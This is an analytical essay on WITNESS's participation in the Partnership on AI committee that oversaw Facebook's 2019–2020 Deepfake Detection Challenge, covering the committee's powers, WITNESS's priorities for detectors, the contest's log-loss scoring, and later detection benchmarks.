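# WITNESS on the Partnership on AI's AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee, 2019–2020

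## What did WITNESS join, and what could the committee decide?

WITNESS is an international human rights organisation that helps people film abuses and use the footage, sometimes in court. By 2019 it had done this work for 26 years. It also presses technology companies to change their products. WITNESS's *Emerging Threats and Opportunities* (2019) cites as examples a face-blurring tool on YouTube and the return of tens of thousands of videos with evidence of war crimes in Syria, which YouTube had deleted because of machine learning. WITNESS therefore already knew what can happen when software misjudges video at scale when, in September 2019, it joined a committee overseeing a contest to build software that detects deepfakes.

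A deepfake is a realistic piece of synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI generates or alters) in which a person appears to say or do something they never said or did. In 2019 that usually meant a video with one person's face swapped for another's. The technique was already "off-the-shelf", according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), a paper from Facebook's AI group. A detector is software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a piece of media. Most detectors are themselves machine-learning models. Developers train them on many videos labeled real or fake, and the models adjust until their predictions fit the labels.

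Machine-learning researchers often approach this kind of problem with a contest. The organiser publishes a large set of labelled examples and keeps others hidden. Contestants train models on the published set and submit them, and the organiser tests them on the hidden set and ranks them on a leaderboard by a single score. Facebook (2019) argued that the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet had contributed a good deal to the boom in deep learning, and that deepfake detection had no comparable benchmark. The weakness of this format is that whoever picks the hidden examples and the score also decides what counts as a good detector, and contestants have little reason to work on anything that doesn't raise the score.

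The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) was a contest of this kind. Facebook announced it with Microsoft, several universities and the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings technology companies together with media organisations, academics and civil society groups. Large companies including Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed PAI in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

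### The route to a seat

In June 2018 WITNESS and the misinformation non-profit First Draft ran what WITNESS describes as the first cross-disciplinary expert meeting on deepfakes. From November 2018 Sam Gregory, then WITNESS's programme director and its public voice on deepfakes, co-chaired PAI's group on the social and societal influence of AI. (PAI and WITNESS call it a working group in some places and an expert group in others.) Facebook, which would later pay for the contest, held the other chair, so it and WITNESS had been running a PAI group together for most of a year before the contest existed.

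That group led to a workshop that PAI, the BBC and WITNESS hosted at the BBC's Old Broadcasting House in London at the end of May 2019. Editors, platform staff, researchers and civil society groups came. *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory, 2019) reports that they split up to discuss how to prove where a piece of media came from, how newsrooms and platforms could coordinate, how to share detection systems, and how to tell the public about fakes that people cannot spot by eye. Under detection, the hosts asked how to get tools to smaller and poorer news organisations, including those in the Global South, three months before anyone announced a contest. The participants also kept drifting from AI to what WITNESS calls shallowfakes, which are misleading videos that people make without AI by lightly editing footage, slowing it down or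 adding a false caption.

The workshop's suggested next steps included shared detection techniques, better methods for confirming provenance and a semi-regular meeting to compare threats, but not a public contest.

PAI announced its AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee on 5 September 2019, the day Facebook announced the DFDC. In *The Partnership on AI Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity* (2019), Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, named eight initial members: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, *The New York Times*, Facebook, Microsoft, First Draft, WITNESS and XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions. All eight had taken part in the London workshop. Amazon became the ninth member in October, through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. WITNESS was the only human rights organisation among the nine.

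WITNESS made its own announcement two weeks after PAI's. In *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*, WITNESS said it would press for detectors that people outside the US and Europe could get and use, that gave explainable results, and that worked on the footage fact-checkers actually face. The committee seats belonged to organisations, and PAI has not published a list of the people who represented them. That December, PAI quoted Gregory of WITNESS on the committee's work. He has since become WITNESS's executive director.

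Most of the dates below come from Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). The date of PAI's report comes from PAI's old web page for the committee, *AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee*, and the date of WITNESS's announcement comes from WITNESS.

- 5 September 2019: Facebook and its partners announce the DFDC, and PAI announces the Steering Committee.
- 19 September 2019: WITNESS announces that it is joining.
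- 21 October 2019: Facebook releases a preview of the dataset, and Amazon Web Services joins the committee.
- 11 December 2019: the contest opens on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with 115,000 training videos.
- 12 March 2020: PAI publishes its report on the lessons of the contest.
- 31 March 2020: the contest closes, after 2,114 participants have submitted 35,109 models.
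- April and May 2020: the organisers run the models on a separate set of hidden videos to find the winners.
- 12 June 2020: Facebook announces the results.

PAI published its report three months before the results, while contestants were still submitting models. Its recommendations draw on the experience of governing a contest and cannot reflect how the winning detectors performed on the final test.

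### What the committee could decide

WITNESS, a committee member, gave the most concrete account of the committee's powers in an April 2020 blog post. It described the committee's first task as oversight and governance of the DFDC, specifically the criteria for scoring and judging, the allocation of money from the challenge fund, and the terms on which participants would share their entries (WITNESS, 2020).

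The scoring rule determines which mistakes lower a contestant's score most. Facebook had committed more than $10 million to the whole effort, of which $1 million went to prizes. WITNESS did not specify how much of the rest the committee had a say over. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) says that entrants could compete without sharing their models and kept the rights to them, but had to open-source their work if they wanted a prize. That condition determined whether the best detectors would be publicly available for fact-checkers to use and forgers to study.

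It is harder to tell what "governance" meant when members disagreed. WITNESS did not say whether the committee voted or whether Facebook had to accept its recommendations, and the deliberations are not public. PAI's own descriptions of the committee's role vary in strength. At the launch, Lyons wrote that the committee and associated organisations would be "independently overseeing" the contest, which included determining its governance and scoring participants. In December, Claire Leibowicz, who led PAI's work in this area, described the committee in *On AI & Media Integrity* (2019) as "guiding" governance and "helping to shape" the scoring tactics, the leaderboard, access to the models and the entry requirements.

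The milder version is probably more reliable, because Lyons was announcing a plan, while Leibowicz was looking back on three months of meetings. Leibowicz's list of topics also overlaps closely with the one WITNESS gave the following spring, except that only WITNESS mentions money. Her account and WITNESS's would fit equally well if the committee gave advice and the organisers mostly took it.

"Independently" is also hard to reconcile with Facebook's role. The company commissioned and paid for the dataset, and its researchers made the face swaps. It also funded the prizes, announced the results, and sat on the committee overseeing the contest. It entered a team of its own, which was ineligible for prize money and missing from the final leaderboard because its last submission had run-time problems. Amazon had a similar but smaller double role. Facebook (2019) announced in October that Amazon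 Web Services was contributing up to $1 million in cloud credits and would help teams put their models on its marketplace. Facebook was open about these arrangements, and a contest of this size needed a funder, but the committee's independence amounted to having outside members alongside the sponsor.

WITNESS noted in the same April post that the committee had no input on the construction of the dataset because of when the committee was formed. Facebook was already commissioning videos on the day PAI announced the committee, and it released a preview of the dataset less than seven weeks later. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) described around 5,000 videos made with paid actors and two face-altering algorithms, and reported how existing detectors scored on them.

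Facebook did take advice from other outsiders. It credited experts at eight universities with feedback and recommendations on the challenge, and Laura Leal-Taixé of the Technical University of Munich joined as an adviser while the dataset was still in development. Irina Kofman, who managed the DFDC programme at Facebook, said that after the October preview the company gathered comments from "academic advisers and partners" and continued improving the data. "Partners" could include committee members, but WITNESS's statement is unqualified, and WITNESS was on the committee. Leibowicz's December post also supports that statement. One of the questions she reported from the committee was how "we eventually construct" a dataset with a realistic mix of harmful deepfakes, which concerns a later contest.

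Missing this mattered a great deal, because a detector learns from its training videos what a fake looks like, and no scoring rule can reward it for catching a kind of fake that the hidden videos don't contain. If WITNESS wanted detectors tested on the material its partners in Brazil or southern Africa were seeing, it needed a say in the dataset, but by September 2019 others controlled that decision. PAI seems to have drawn the same lesson. According to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), PAI's report advised future organisers to bring in outside groups early enough to affect the design of the data.

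### Civil society inside PAI after the contest

Another human rights organisation, the digital rights group Access Now, resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020, about a year after joining. In its letter to PAI's leadership, Access Now described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI's output could never fit that position.

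Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She saw early signs of incremental change in corporate members' choices, such as Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the DFDC.

That example is weak evidence of PAI's influence. Facebook and Microsoft were among the contest's founders, and Facebook was its main funder, so their participation shows little about what PAI persuaded them to do. Lyons did not give an example of a rule that Facebook changed because the committee asked, which would have been better evidence. VentureBeat also observed that PAI rarely discloses which members contributed to its policy papers, which makes such examples hard for others to find.

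Access Now's letter also has limits as evidence. Access Now was not one of the Steering Committee's nine members, the letter doesn't mention the DFDC, and part of the complaint is about a ban that PAI had never promised to support. Access Now was judging PAI as a whole, and PAI would not take up its main demand. WITNESS had a seat on the committee and made narrower requests, so it could reasonably have had a different experience.

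WITNESS stayed on the committee, which continued for several years after the contest. When the technology non-profit Meedan joined, at some point after Facebook had renamed itself Meta, the committee was meeting every two weeks, and Meedan listed WITNESS as a current member, now alongside Google and Adobe. The committee's main product in this period was PAI's Synthetic Media Framework, guidelines for making and distributing synthetic media responsibly, which 18 organisations have adopted. WITNESS wrote one of the case studies on putting the guidelines into practice. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) takes an example of creative disclosure from that case study, the halo effect in the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*.

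In 2025 PAI moved this work into a new programme on AI and human connection, which also covers chatbots and companionship and has a new steering committee. Partnership on AI's *How Can AI Fortify Informed and Connected Communities?* named experts from four organisations as the committee's first members: the child-safety group Thorn, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the CBC. WITNESS was not one of the four, though PAI had yet to announce the full committee. The programme's current page, Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection*, lists two active workstreams, one on synthetic and manipulated content and another on psychological well-being that began in autumn 2026.

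WITNESS remains a PAI partner. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists it but not Access Now. According to the same report, corporations supply 53 per cent of PAI's revenue and philanthropy supplies the rest.

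## What did WITNESS ask of deepfake detectors, and on what evidence?

When WITNESS joined the Steering Committee, it set out three priorities: accessibility, explainable results and relevance to real conditions. A detector could rank first on a leaderboard and still do badly on all three.

### The three priorities

Making a detector accessible takes more than offering it as a free download. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020), the report on a workshop in Malaysia, Gregory told participants that many research projects published their detectors' code, but that journalists had no ready-made tools and nobody was yet selling one. Even an accurate detector doesn't meet the accessibility priority if only programmers can use it, or if a company licenses it to just a few big broadcasters. In DW Innovation's *In-Depth Interview*, Gregory said that giving detectors only to outlets such as the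 BBC and *The New York Times* would leave out 90 per cent of the world. Adoption is a further problem, because even a free tool can go unused if it comes only in English or takes longer than a newsroom can wait.

Explainability determines what a journalist can do with a detector's result. Many detectors are neural networks that output a number between 0 and 1. Even if such a detector were right 95 times in 100, a journalist could report only that a computer had labelled the video fake. WITNESS argued that people already distrusted both the media and unexplained algorithms, so an unexplained result would convince few of them.

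A better result might show where in the picture the forgery is. Francesco Marra, a forensics researcher at the University of Naples Federico II who spoke at two WITNESS workshops, distinguished this task (localisation) from deciding whether something is forged. He also described clues that a layperson can follow, such as inconsistent shadows or weather that doesn't match the records for that day. But Marra expected the physical and visual clues to fade as forgeries improved. He considered the statistical traces that cameras and editing software leave in the pixels more robust, but these are the hardest to explain. Gregory gives an example of a clue that faded in *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies*. In 2018 the researcher Siwei Lyu reported that people in deepfakes didn't blink normally, and news outlets passed this on as a tip. Within weeks Lyu was receiving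 deepfakes that blinked. WITNESS's demand for explanations therefore has a drawback, because the evidence that is easiest to explain may also be the easiest for forgers to remove.

The demand for relevance to real conditions covered several problems, including video compression. Messaging apps and social networks compress video, shrinking the file by discarding fine detail, and may do so again each time someone re-shares it. That detail contains much of the evidence forensic software relies on. A detector that does very well on clean files can therefore fail on the same videos after they have been sent through WhatsApp.

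Detectors can also miss videos that are only partly fake. Suppose someone alters four seconds of a two-minute video, and a detector scores each frame and averages the scores. Even if it gives every altered frame a perfect 1.0 and every genuine frame 0.05, the average is only about 0.08, and the video passes as real. WITNESS also wanted detectors that people could use in real time, which rules out even an excellent model if it takes all night to run on a server.

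### The meetings behind the priorities

The case for realistic conditions came largely from a meeting WITNESS held with George Washington University in February 2019. It brought researchers who build forensic tools together with people who verify footage professionally: fact-checkers, journalists who gather news from social media, and investigators who work from open sources such as posts and satellite images. Gregory and French report in *How do we work together to detect AI-manipulated media?* that the two communities had little contact. The researchers had too few real cases to train their tools on, while the practitioners did most of their checking by hand and didn't know about tools the researchers took for granted.

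The practitioners said they had to make fast decisions about a large volume of low-quality footage. They pointed out that a forger often needs only to raise doubt, so the fake doesn't have to be flawless. They wanted tools that gave a degree of certainty or flagged anomalies for a human to review. They also wanted to understand the science well enough to explain to the public how they had caught a fake.

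WITNESS then discussed deepfakes with grassroots activists and media makers in Brazil in May 2019, according to WITNESS (2019), and held a national meeting in São Paulo on 25 July with journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and civic activists, some of them from favelas. WITNESS's *Deepfakes*, the English report on the São Paulo meeting, lists eight priority threats without scores. The first is attacks on the reputations of journalists and activists, and another is that courts and newsrooms would stop trusting genuine video. Participants asked for detectors that were "cheap, accessible and explainable", for media literacy work that dealt with misinformation in general, and for more openness from the platforms.

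WITNESS published the priorities in September 2019, so only these meetings and earlier ones could have shaped them. The workshops in Pretoria and Malaysia came later and are better read as a check on the priorities.

The Pretoria workshop, which WITNESS ran with the university's Centre for Human Rights on 26 November 2019, had 30 participants from six African countries, Britain and Italy. Johnson (2020) explains in *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* that participants stuck coloured dots on a board of possible threats to mark which were most important, which were easiest to tackle and which needed most collaboration. Attacks on the credibility of public figures, human rights defenders and journalists ranked near the top, as did leaks of real material with a few good fakes mixed in. Discussion in the US tended to focus on foreign interference, but the grassroots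 groups in Pretoria were more afraid of their own governments, for example of a faked video that seemed to justify police violence.

More than half of the Pretoria participants chose to discuss public literacy rather than detection. The literacy group's top-ranked idea was to translate the terminology into local languages. The smaller detection group asked for clear documentation of existing tools and for image search inside social platforms, including a way to check for old images in WhatsApp. Participants also worried that advanced detectors would take a long time to reach grassroots groups, and that nobody was teaching people to interpret the results.

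The meeting in Malaysia on 3 March 2020 brought together 35 people from across Southeast Asia and from India, Sri Lanka and Taiwan, each with 12 dots to place. Facebook sent a representative. Among broad categories, participants worried most about a "zero trust" world in which people no longer believe any footage. Among specific threats, they worried most about gender-based attacks on activists and journalists. Literacy again drew the largest discussion group. On detection, WITNESS records requests for access to tools, shared forensic capacity and a database of experts whom journalists could consult. When the organisers asked who understood media forensics, nobody said they did.

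The broad agreement between regions is weaker evidence than it looks. In both Pretoria and Malaysia, participants ranked threats that WITNESS had carried over from earlier workshops. They discussed solutions after WITNESS had presented its own list, which already included the question of who has access to detectors. Marra gave the talk on detection at both meetings. WITNESS staff ran the discussions, and when some participants in Malaysia doubted that deepfakes were urgent, Gregory argued that they were. One of the meeting's stated aims was to inform WITNESS's advocacy. The participants were also small groups of invited specialists, so the dots and stars don't measure opinion across their regions.

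The results that didn't particularly suit a campaign about detectors are more persuasive, such as the preference for literacy work and the suggestion in Malaysia that it might be better not to use the word "deepfake" at all. Of the three priorities, accessibility has the broadest support, since some version of it came up at every meeting. Explainability has less support, because practitioners asked for it in February and in São Paulo, but it isn't among the next steps participants proposed at the end of the Malaysia workshop. Relevance to real conditions hardly depends on the workshops, because anyone with a detector and some compressed videos can test it.

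### Were deepfakes the right problem?

The participants in São Paulo considered deepfake detection a luxury while they still had no easy way to check whether a video on WhatsApp was an old one with a new caption. A deepfake detector can't check that. If someone captions real footage of a 2017 riot as yesterday's, a good detector will correctly find no sign of AI, and a careless reader may take this to mean that the caption is true.

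They wanted reverse video search, which finds earlier copies of a clip, including lightly edited ones. WITNESS had already urged platforms to build it after its expert meeting in June 2018. Gregory later told DW Innovation that the clearest and most consistent demand, mainly from journalists and fact-checkers, was for help showing that a video was out of context.

In April 2020 WITNESS supported this argument by writing that, in a survey of COVID-19 fact-checks collected by First Draft, 59 per cent of videos were miscontextualised or reconfigured existing content. The figure appears to come from the Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, which drew on First Draft's collection. If so, WITNESS misdescribed it. The 59 per cent is a share of 225 pieces of misinformation in all formats, including a widely shared post of medical advice. Mislabelled images and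 videos made up 24 per cent. The sample was also entirely in English and couldn't capture what spread in private messages, where WITNESS's partners had some of their worst problems. WITNESS's argument still mostly holds, because the researchers found no deepfakes in the sample.

WITNESS also argued for preparing early. Its staff told the Pretoria workshop that deepfakes were not yet widespread, but that the tools were getting cheaper and easier to use, they were moving into ordinary apps, and people were starting to sell fakes as a service. In European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, Gregory added that decisions in the US and Brussels about detection and law would soon affect everyone, so people elsewhere had to be heard before those decisions were made. The DFDC is a fair example, since the committee came too late to influence the dataset.

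Deepfakes were already a serious problem for women. The Pretoria and Malaysia reports both cite an estimate by the detection company Deeptrace that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornography or other abuse aimed at women. One target was the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. A count of COVID-19 fact-checks would not include any of this abuse. But detectors are of limited use here too, because even an obvious fake can humiliate the person in it.

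WITNESS asked for work on both shallowfakes and deepfakes, which is possible even though they compete for the same money and staff. Later figures mostly support that position. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checked claims, found that AI-generated content was extremely rare until it suddenly became prominent, though false context was still more common than altered content when data collection ended in late 2023. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026), a network that includes fact-checkers, counted AI-made or AI-altered content in 210 of 1,361 fact-checks (15 per cent) in June 2026. It attributed that month's rise partly to a craze for AI-generated World Cup "fan cams". The share reached 18 per cent in July, according to Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026). In Britain, AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter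 of everything the charity Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026).

The remainder isn't all shallowfakes, since fact-checkers also deal with speeches and written claims. These counts cover every sort of AI-made content, a much broader category than the face swaps that dominated the DFDC. Still, WITNESS was right about which problem was larger in 2020, and anyone who took its advice to prepare had about three years before AI fakes became common in fact-checks.

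### A clip arrives on WhatsApp

A reader might send a fact-checker in Johannesburg a 40-second clip in which a local activist seems to call for attacks on foreigners. The clip is blurry because it has been through several WhatsApp groups, and the fact-checker can't search those groups to find out where it started.

She first looks for an earlier version. Without reverse video search, she has to split the clip into still frames, which a browser extension called InVID can do, and run them through an image search. If she finds an original in which the activist says something else, she only has to publish the two clips side by side so her readers can see the difference.

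Suppose she finds nothing and tries a detector, which returns 0.87. This means there is an 87 per cent chance the clip is fake only if the developers have checked the detector's scores against clips as degraded as hers. If they trained it on cleaner video, it may be reacting to the compression. Gregory advises journalists to corroborate any sign of synthesis by other means, so she calls the activist and compares the street in the background with Google Street View.

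Then she has to persuade people who may not trust her. If she says "Our software gave it 0.87," they can reply that the software is wrong or biased. If the detector had marked the activist's mouth between the twelfth and sixteenth seconds as processed differently from the rest of the picture, she could show those frames and ask an outside expert to examine the same spot. The detector might still be mistaken, and she would need some training to notice. She also has to decide whether to publish, because a debunk can spread a rumour that few people have seen. Gregory and French mention that Comprova, a group of Brazilian newsrooms, debunked around 300 items during an election but published only about 150 of the debunks.

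Her next clip may be genuine footage of a police beating that the police dismiss as a deepfake. Favela groups in Brazil told WITNESS they expected this to happen to their own videos. Researchers call the advantage the police would gain the "liar's dividend". A low score would be little help to her, because the partly faked two-minute video described earlier also scored 0.08, and as Gregory warns, finding no trace of tampering does not prove there was none.

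## What did the leaderboard measure, and what did it miss?

Contestants in the DFDC had a narrower task than a fact-checker examining a clip from WhatsApp. Their software had to estimate the probability that each ten-second video contained a swapped face, and the leaderboard ranked entries by how close those estimates came to the right answers. The usefulness of a good score outside the contest depended on which videos Facebook had chosen and how the scoring penalized mistakes.

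### The test videos

Facebook commissioned footage of 3,426 paid actors speaking in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, without professional lighting or make-up. All agreed to let software alter their faces, whereas several earlier datasets used YouTube videos of public figures. Only 960 of the actors appear in the finished dataset because time and computing power ran short, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*.

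Most of the fakes came from a deepfake autoencoder, the design used in free programs such as DeepFaceLab. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the face from them. To swap two people's faces, a developer trains one encoder on both people and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learns what the faces share, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns one person's features. Running the first person's frames through the second person's decoder produces the second person's face in the first person's pose. Facebook added four other face-swap methods, some with less realistic results, to represent low-effort fakes.

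The contest used three main sets of ten-second clips:

- The training set had 119,154 clips, of which 83.9 per cent were fake.
- The public test set had 4,000 clips, half of them fake, with actors who did not appear in the training set and one extra face-swap method.
- The private test set had 10,000 clips, half of them fake. Facebook had commissioned half of the clips and found the other half on the internet.

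Facebook also altered about 79 per cent of the commissioned test clips, for example by blurring them, lowering the resolution, compressing them more heavily or adding text over them. This partly met WITNESS's request for realistic conditions, although one round of random alterations isn't the same as the damage to a video forwarded through several WhatsApp groups.

Other things WITNESS wanted had no effect on the score. Contestants submitted one number per clip, so a team gained nothing by marking where the forgery was or by explaining it. The contest also didn't test for shallowfakes. Speed didn't affect the score as long as a team processed the private set within 90 hours on a data-centre graphics chip. That allowed about 32 seconds per clip, and most teams needed about four seconds.

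The labels left another gap, which WITNESS did not raise in its April 2020 post. Facebook swapped the voices in some clips but didn't count this as a deepfake, so a clip with a cloned voice and an untouched face counted as "real" in the scoring, even though a fake voice could make an activist seem to call for violence. Journalists at a PAI workshop in May 2020 also worried about changes outside the face. Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* gives the example of someone altering the weather in footage of a troop deployment, which could mislead investigators about its date.

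### How log loss works

The organisers ranked entries by log loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over all clips, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer and ln is the natural logarithm. A lower score is better. If a detector gives a fake clip a 0.99 probability of being fake, the penalty is 0.01. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

A program that outputs 0.5 for every video always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.693 on any set. That score is a useful baseline because it requires no ability to tell real videos from fake ones. About 40 per cent of the submissions did no better on the private set.

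Log loss also penalises overconfidence. Suppose two detectors each get nine clips out of ten right. The first gives its chosen answer 99 per cent every time, and the second gives it 90 per cent. The first scores 0.47 and the second a better 0.33, because the first was more confident about the clip it got wrong. This is sensible for a tool whose users will read its output as a probability, but it also lets a contestant improve a score by making the detector more cautious, without making it better at telling fakes from genuine clips.

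### From paid actors to the internet

The private test changed the ranking considerably. Selim Seferbekov, a machine-learning engineer, won the $500,000 first prize after ranking fourth on the public leaderboard, and the team that finished second had been 37th. The log losses below come from the DFDC paper, and the public ranks come from Facebook.

| Team | Public rank | All private clips | Commissioned clips | Internet clips |
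|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

On internet clips the winner barely beat the program that always answers 0.5, and third-placed NTechLab did worse than it.

The detectors still did better than guessing on internet clips. The best ROC-AUC was 0.734, which means the best detector would score a random fake above a random genuine clip about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best average precision was 0.753. This measure averages the precision (the share of flagged videos that are fake) while moving down a list of clips sorted from most to least suspicious. Guessing would give about 0.5, since about half the clips were fake. NTechLab's result on internet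 clips therefore looks like overconfidence, with its detector ranking the most obvious fakes near the top of the list but giving scores that were too extreme to clips it got wrong.

A detector's usefulness depends on how many fakes the user needs to catch. When Seferbekov's detector was set to catch only the easiest tenth of the internet fakes, 98 per cent of the clips it flagged were fake. When it was set to catch nine tenths of them, only 54 per cent of the flagged clips were fake. At that setting, in a batch of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine clips, it would flag about 770 of the genuine ones.

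Facebook's researchers pointed out that models which did well on commissioned clips tended to do well on internet clips, and argued that training on the dataset was therefore useful in practice. The correlation is real, but it covers all the submissions, many of which were close to random, and any detector that works will beat those on both kinds of video. Among the top five, the order nearly reverses. NTechLab was best on commissioned clips and worst on internet clips, while The Medics were worst on commissioned clips and second best on internet clips. Some of this reversal comes from selecting the five best combined scores, which excludes teams that did badly on both. Even so, the correlation gave a newsroom little help in choosing between the leading detectors.

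The contest's best-known figure, the winner's accuracy of 65.18 per cent, is hard to interpret because sources describe it differently. Facebook reported it for the whole private set, and Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, likewise took it as the share of all videos judged correctly. Partnership on AI described it as the share of fakes detected. VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* used a figure from the public set instead.

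Facebook's announced overall accuracy of 65 per cent fits badly with its own log losses. A detector that was 95 per cent sure of every answer, and right 95 per cent of the time, would score 0.199, almost exactly what Seferbekov's detector scored on the commissioned clips. If Seferbekov's was that accurate on those clips, it must have been right on only about 35 per cent of the internet clips to average 65 per cent overall, which is much worse than chance. The 65 per cent figure more plausibly describes the internet half alone, though that contradicts Facebook's announcement.

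### When fakes are rare

Half the clips in both test sets were fake. The share on a social network is far smaller, so a clip flagged there is more likely to be real than one flagged in the tests, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

A detector that catches 900 out of 1,000 fakes and wrongly flags 50 out of 1,000 genuine videos has a precision of 95 per cent, because 900 of the 950 videos it flags are fake. If there were still 1,000 fakes but 100,000 genuine videos, the same detector would wrongly flag 5,000, and its precision would fall to 900 out of 5,900, or 15 per cent. A moderator reviewing the flagged videos would find that about six in seven were genuine.

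Facebook's researchers wrote that deepfakes might make up less than one in a million videos in realistic conditions. They proposed a weighted precision, which multiplies the number of false alarms to reflect how common genuine videos are. With a weight of 100, the leading detectors' precision dropped steeply. The researchers still ranked entries by log loss, because weighted precision can be very small and noisy, and they only needed to put contestants in order.

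That choice hid some large differences. The first two teams were less than 0.001 apart on the leaderboard. But when both detectors were set to catch the easiest tenth of the internet fakes, Seferbekov's raised about two false alarms for every 100 fakes it caught, and WM's raised nearly eight. If genuine videos were 100 times as common as fakes, their precision would be roughly 33 and 12 per cent. That difference would matter much more to a platform than the one that decided the prize.

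The calculation is less alarming for the fact-checker in Johannesburg, who checks clips that somebody already suspects, because fakes are presumably much more common among them. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) distinguishes close examination of a suspect video from automated scanning of an entire platform. The DFDC paper gives expert examination of pre-selected videos as a case where log loss may be appropriate, so on this point Facebook's score suited WITNESS's partners better than it suited Facebook. The partners' problem was that the models' probabilities became unreliable on unfamiliar footage.

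WITNESS's April post doesn't discuss rarity. The argument comes from Facebook's paper and, three months before it, from PAI.

### PAI's advice and WITNESS's verdict

PAI published its report on the contest in March 2020. Leibowicz (2020) announced six insights with recommendations in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised the advice. PAI wanted scoring rules that discouraged gaming and overfitting (fitting a model so closely to the known examples that it fails on new ones) and that accounted for generated videos being much rarer than authentic ones. It also recommended using data with varied settings and the kinds of content people actually encounter.

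The design recommendations were further from what the DFDC had done. PAI suggested spending part of the prize money on the user interface and judging entries partly on whether a non-specialist could understand the results, for instance with a box marking the altered region. It also wanted frequent contests, as well as exercises in which one team attacks the detectors while another defends them, and it had a proposal on delaying the release of code. After the contest, Facebook arranged for university teams in Oxford, Singapore and Munich to attack the winning models, but these attacks didn't affect the prizes.

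Some of this amounts to self-criticism. Leibowicz had written in December that the committee was helping to shape the scoring. Three months later, PAI recommended that scores account for how rare fakes are, which log loss does not do when half the test set is fake. Members may have raised the point and lost the argument, or noticed it too late.

WITNESS was pleased that many of the recommendations reflected concerns that it "and others" on the committee had raised, but said that critical concerns remained about global accessibility. It didn't identify any recommendation as its own. The advice on explanations and realistic data closely matches two of its three priorities, but journalists and researchers on the committee could have asked for the same things.

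PAI's later workshop also raised doubts about marking the altered region. PAI noted that heat maps and similar displays might be easier to interpret than a number, but that nobody had rigorously tested this. The one explanation participants identified as clearly useful was a verified copy of the original.

### Newer tests

Detectors still perform worse on real cases than on research datasets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on fakes that circulated in 2024, collected from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It found that the AUC of leading open-source video detectors fell by 50 per cent compared with earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

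Some contest organisers have since made their tests harder to game. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball et al., 2026) describes SAFE, a 2025 contest that released no data to its 12 teams while it was running. The test had genuine videos from 21 kinds of source, including dashcams and social media, and fakes from 13 generators. Some of the sources and generators appeared only in the final test. A separate task used videos that the organisers had compressed, resized or filmed off a screen with a webcam. Detectors transferred surprisingly well to new generators but lost accuracy on the processed videos. The paper cites PAI's report among several works that motivated the design, which is some evidence that the recommendations reached later organisers. SAFE still didn't account for the rarity of fakes, because its main score gave equal weight to accuracy on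 fake and genuine videos.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer progress on damaged media. The organisers degraded face images with noise, compression and other effects, some of them absent from the supplied training data. The winner's AUC was 0.922 on the public test and 0.917 on the private one, and the organisers saw no major changes in ranking. This is a much better result than the DFDC's, but the shift from public to private test was easier. The contest used still images, and all its sets drew on the same source collection, whereas Facebook's private test switched half the clips to internet footage. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at a given cut-off. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated images, instead reports how many fakes a detector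 catches while its false-alarm rate stays below a fixed limit.

*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest that scores both the verdict and a written explanation, with separate explanations for technical and general readers. This is close to what WITNESS and PAI wanted, but a wrong verdict can still come with a simple, plausible explanation, which a general reader may find more convincing than a number alone.

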